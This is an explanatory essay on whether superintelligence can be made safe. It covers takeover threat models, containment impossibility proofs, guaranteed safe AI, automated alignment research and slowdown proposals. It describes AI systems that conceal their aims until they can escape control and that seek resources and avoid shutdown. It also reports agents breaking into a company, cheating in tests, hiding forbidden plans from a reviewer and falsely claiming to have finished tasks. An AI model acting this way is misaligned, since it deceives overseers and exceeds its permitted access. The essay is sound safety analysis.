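A superintelligence would probably understand what its developers meant. Some people conclude that it would therefore not sedate anybody, but a system can know what people want without pursuing it. Fraudsters understand what their victims want, and many of OpenAI's agents recognised that their attack was unethical before joining it.

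A superintelligence would still make mistakes. According to one argument, any intelligence, however great, has to learn hard real-world tasks by failing at them. A superintelligence could read everything ever written about dementia and still not know how one frightened man will react when a machine tries to bathe him. It would have to try, and he would suffer the consequences of its mistakes.

The argument is right that thinking cannot replace all experience, but it does not establish how much failure is necessary. Medical students learn from other people's errors and practise on dummies before they treat anyone. A superintelligence could do the same, pass each lesson to all its copies and choose trials in which failure does little harm. Needing ten failures where a person needs a thousand would be a great improvement in a kitchen, but ten would still be too many in a task where one failure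 is a disaster.

The overseers would also have to learn from failures, and the most pessimistic researchers think they would not get the chance.

### The case for expecting disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, set out this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, from the same year, argues that nobody should build a superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

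1. Developers do not write a system's aims. They reward behaviour, and many different aims would produce the same rewarded behaviour. The aim that training happens to produce will probably differ from the intended one, and the difference may show only when the system has options it never had in training.
2. A system that can do long, difficult tasks has to pursue its aims persistently and find ways around obstacles.
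3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence, and harder to achieve after a shutdown. The system therefore has a reason to gain resources and stay switched on, even if it bears nobody any ill will.
4. A superintelligence would know when an attempt to escape human control would fail, so it would behave well until it could succeed.
5. The first serious failure could then be irreversible. Safety methods that developers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat them.

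Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People ended up wanting things that used to go along with leaving descendants, such as sex and sweet food, and then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Nobody could have guessed those inventions by watching our ancestors, who had no way to make them.

The comparison supports the first step, but it is imperfect. Developers can at least try to inspect a model, find unwanted motives and train them away before release, which had no equivalent in evolution. They also start with a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may make human-like aims more likely than if its aims were drawn arbitrarily from all possible aims.

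The third step depends on the system's goal. A system whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible can always use another data centre, whereas one whose goal is to finish a translation by noon gains little from taking over a power station. Even the translation system would do better if nobody switched it off before noon. The concern is not purely theoretical, because in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a company to get a good score. That was far from an attempt to take over the world, but the agents sought access they should not have had as a means to something else.

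### Why others expect time to learn

Many researchers accept much of this argument but reject its conclusion. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn useful things before then. Weaker systems can already deceive their users, cheat on tests and resist correction. If abilities grow gradually, developers can study these failures while they are still survivable, and each new system will differ only slightly from one they have already examined.

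Gradual progress might also allow several years in which AI systems were about as good as human researchers but not yet able to overpower anyone. Millions of copies could then work on safety under close supervision. Partial success in giving them the right aims might be enough, because a system with somewhat wrong aims could still be useful if other systems checked its work and it had little to gain from rebelling.

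The two sides disagree most about whether anything important changes when a system becomes able to defeat its overseers. A bridge that holds 90 tonnes will usually hold 91, because it can't choose when to fail. A system that behaves well only because it is too weak to do otherwise would pass every test until it was strong enough to defeat them. Gradual progress helps greatly with unintentional failures, but it helps with deliberate concealment only if developers catch it in systems that are not yet very good at hiding things.

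Pessimists add that developers may not use the time they have to learn. OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June 2026 and carried on testing until its agents attacked another company. Gradualists can reply that the company did eventually pause and shelve a model, which shows it learning from a survivable failure. Both points are fair, but neither settles what would happen if the next failure were harder to see.

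A slower danger would remain even without a sudden failure. Suppose many different AI systems exist, and most are considerate towards people. Those that take more resources will be able to make more copies of themselves, so after many generations they may dominate, even if they were few at the start. Preventing this would require either lasting agreement among the considerate systems or an authority strong enough to restrain the others.

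A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still be dangerous. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence has or gives its user. A fully aligned system would do what its user intended, even if that user were a doomsday cult. By this reasoning, safe operation among people requires both alignment and control over who gives the orders.

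### The halting-problem argument

Some researchers have claimed that they can answer this question mathematically. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no general method can tell whether a superintelligence will harm people. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 and attracted a lot of press attention.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called a tester. Somebody could then write a second program that takes any program's code as input, uses the tester to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When the second program receives its own code, it stops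 if the tester predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop. The tester is wrong either way, so no tester can always be right.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anybody, and then does something harmful.
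3. The new program harms people if T stops. If T never stops, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
4. Harm's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and conclude that nobody could guarantee its containment.

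The proof is valid, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, points out that the proof concerns a test for arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know whether particular programs are safe. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

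One of the paper's examples now illustrates this. Alfonseca and colleagues described the search for "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 there were still about 40 programs with only five states that nobody had managed to analyze. In 2024 a volunteer project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the whole five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

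An overseer could also keep the system safe without a test that is right every time, by blocking every action that nobody can prove safe. An earlier paper, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), notes that the halting result does not rule out a method that gives correct answers for some inputs. But the overseer would also block some safe actions, perhaps so many that the system becomes useless.

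*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed checking system must fail to certify some safe behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. Its suggested remedy is for the AI to attach a proof to each decision, so that the checker only has to verify the proof, not find one. Checking a proof can take very little intelligence even when finding it takes a great deal. For example, a small kernel checked the 17 million lines of Claude's Riemann proof.

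Other impossibility results depend on equally strict definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible if a safe system never makes a false claim and an AGI always matches or exceeds human ability. No doctor meets that standard of safety, yet patients sensibly trust doctors. A system operates safely among people if it causes serious harm rarely enough, and none of these theorems rules that out.

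Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but thought the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. That is possible in principle, but nobody builds the leading systems that way. Today's agents routinely write and run new programs, and the network that controls them consists of trained weights that nobody designed to be verified.

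### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to design for proof is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term for any system that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
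- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the model is right, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

One of their examples is a household robot. Its world model would cover different home layouts and the robot's physical limits, and its specification would include moving safely around people. The controller could remain an unreadable neural network, as long as the verifier could show that its actions met the specification. People would not have to understand the proof either, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it. In principle, a superintelligence could therefore prove to its overseers that its plans were safe, even if they could not have devised those plans themselves.

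The guarantee applies to the model, however, and the robot will work in a real home. Let e be the proved upper limit on the chance of harm if the model is right, and let w be the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. At worst, harm always follows when the model is wrong, so:

chance of harm ≤ (1 − w) × e + w ≤ e + w

These invented figures show which term matters.

| Proved limit (e) | Chance that the model is wrong (w) | Upper limit on the real risk (e + w) |
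|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1.0001% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0101% |

Making the proof a million times stronger, from the first row to the third, hardly changes the limit, while making the model a hundred times more trustworthy lowers it almost a hundredfold. In a computer chip, w can be tiny because engineers built the chip to match their model. In a home, with its pets, visitors and worn-out stair carpet, w will usually be far larger than e.

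Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a system that runs for a long time. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose a household robot performs 200 actions a day and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is then about 93% after one year and 48% after ten. These are lower limits, since many errors in the model would harm nobody.

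Estimating ε raises the testing problem again, because showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free actions. But a world model makes testing easier in one way: when a cup slides further than the model predicted, engineers learn that the model is wrong without anyone getting hurt. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens while the robot works, and switch to a simple backup controller when the two differ. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for driverless cars that encounter conditions their model doesn't cover.

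People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to an AGI. They suggest listing the things each person might do and requiring the safety proof to hold for all of them. Somebody will eventually do something that a narrow list leaves out, but if the list includes a child running into a robot's arm at any moment from any direction, the only provably safe robot may be one that never moves its arm.

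The specification can also be wrong, which would add a third term to the sum. "Never upset a grieving widow" is harder to write in mathematics than "never push harder than a set limit." Developers can use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable system may find actions that satisfy the stand-in and still hurt people.

### Criticism and progress since 2024

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he writes, it would be very difficult for software to get models and data about the starting conditions that are accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic compares asking for one kind of biological guarantee to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.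 He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because the AI would need to understand only one way to cause harm, while a safety guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI's model might also be in a form that nobody could inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them visible.

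*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports further work on such guarantees but concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the leading models behave. Yu's survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, memory, evaluation of plans and later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version together, so that software can check the symbolic one. Parts of this already work separately, but the combination is still mostly a plan.

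The largest practical effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put its funding at £59 million and described nine teams working on applications, including one that would coordinate heat pumps and car batteries on the power grid. ARIA later cancelled an £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*), because it expected ordinary leading models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). The programme has since moved towards application, and ARIA expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can specify exactly what a system should do.

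A result from November 2026 suggests this is a sensible place to start. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove important security properties of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, the project took four weeks and found no new flaws in the parts it covered. The proof failed on older versions of the protocol because of flaws that Signal had already fixed, which suggests the method can detect real errors.

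The agents worked on the finished program that a phone's processor runs, not the more readable source code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that they wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million more to connect that mathematics to the program's individual instructions. They flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. An earlier project of this kind, the verified compiler CompCert, took six years.

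AI is therefore making proofs much easier to produce, which lowers e but helps much less with w. Signal's program handles numbers and precisely defined messages, and it contains no neural network whose behaviour anyone had to prove. By 2030, similar methods could plausibly protect the sandboxes that hold AI agents and the limiters that restrain robots. A meaningful guarantee for everything a general robot does in a home would need models of people and objects that nobody yet knows how to build, and 2035 is probably too early to expect one.

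### AI that does alignment research

If people cannot solve alignment quickly enough, AI systems might do it for them. The best test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026). The researchers asked AI agents to train small open models out of ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking.

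Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Each one read the existing research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely. The evaluators rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

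The top-scoring method improved the model's behaviour on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

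The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would score well by luck. But five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the computers that trained the models.

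In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, close to the finished Opus 4.8's 72%. The experiment is relevant to superintelligence because a weaker system was aligning a stronger one, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

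Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the records and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because a reviewer with the same weights may share the agents' blind spots.

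All ten problems also had benchmarks, which made them suitable for automation. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the most important parts of alignment research lack benchmarks. Researchers can't put a superintelligence in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to judge what safer, indirect evidence implies. Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

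Combining good evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in 10 million. But if all ten assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and there is a 5% chance that this is false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. If AI systems with the same weights and training data did the research, such shared errors would be more likely, and the systems could produce far more studies than anyone could check.

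Signs of the problem already appear in simpler work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Those false claims are easy to catch because the testers know the tasks are impossible, but nobody checking a new theory of alignment would know the right answer in advance.

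For this approach to work by 2030, AI companies would need trustworthy research agents within a year or two, and those agents would have to improve alignment as fast as others improved capability. Chen and colleagues doubt that alignment would improve as fast. Their agents needed 30 minutes of training per attempt, but failures that appear only after days of work take days to test. People would also need to be able to judge the final safety assessment or have a proven way to delegate that judgment. A date of 2035 allows more time to develop such a method, but only if nobody builds a superintelligence before the method is ready.

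### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed avoiding general agents. He argued that AI could reach superhuman ability as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design proteins and a third write software, including new services. People would choose which services to combine. No single system would need lasting aims of its own, so the argument that an AI would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown would mostly not apply.

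Experience supports parts of this idea. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes and has never broken into a company's computer systems. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, partly because they do one job in approved places. Limited jobs also make testing practical, since each service can build its own track record.

But developers have mostly built general models instead. Training one general model and giving it different instructions is cheaper than building a thousand specialised ones, and many customers want an agent that takes over a whole project. A general model asked only to translate still has its other abilities, and an attacker or a fault in its training could cause it to use them.

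Separate services might also combine in ways that nobody planned, as OpenAI's test agents did through their message board. Even if the services are well separated, someone or something has to coordinate them. People doing this would be the slowest part of the process and would be tempted to delegate it. An AI that did it over months with few limits would be very close to the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

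Companies could build many more narrow systems by 2030 with methods they already have. But these would prevent the dangers of a general superintelligence only if they satisfied enough customers that nobody found it worthwhile to build a general one, or if laws forbade building it. A set of narrow services might keep an office running by 2035, but it is less clear that it could look after a toddler. The narrow systems would also have to remain limited in what they can do, not only in what people ask of them.

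### Slowing down to gain time

All these methods need time, and developers could provide some by slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

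Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and better auditing will slow development only if somebody acts on the auditors' findings. The United States also announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI. Those steps are useful preparation for an agreement on the pace of development but do not amount to one.

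Even sharing models for testing has proved difficult among allies. In October 2026 the UK government confirmed that its AI Security Institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that this followed accounts that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute had said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The institute's access to models depends on voluntary agreements, so a company or another government can end it.

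A slowdown would help less if it slowed safety research as well as capability research. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a superintelligence safe needs six more years of research at the present pace, but companies could build one in three years. Halving the pace of capability research would give safety researchers the six years they need. But they study the newest models and use them as assistants, so the slowdown could delay their work too. If they worked a quarter slower, they would need eight years and would still be two years short.

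There are also reasons not to slow down. Delay postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, including medical treatments for people who are dying now. A pause that only careful companies observed would let less careful ones take the lead. Chips and training methods would also keep improving during the pause, so progress could be faster and harder to control when it ended. These objections apply most strongly to a pause by a single company or country, and least to one that every leading developer observes and others can verify.

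Checking compliance with an agreement is partly a technical problem, and proof may be more useful here than in a kitchen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips with provable limits on where and how long they can run, or with a switch for slowing them down remotely. Inspectors could then verify compliance without trusting the companies or understanding their models. Nobody has yet shown that such chips would withstand a determined government that had them in its own laboratories.

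For a slowdown to make a difference by 2030, the leading American and Chinese developers would have to agree on one within perhaps a year or two, while AI research is speeding up and both governments see AI as a source of power. Keeping the slowdown in place until 2035 would require agreement from many more parties than the few needed today, because more companies and countries will be able to build a dangerous system as training gets cheaper.
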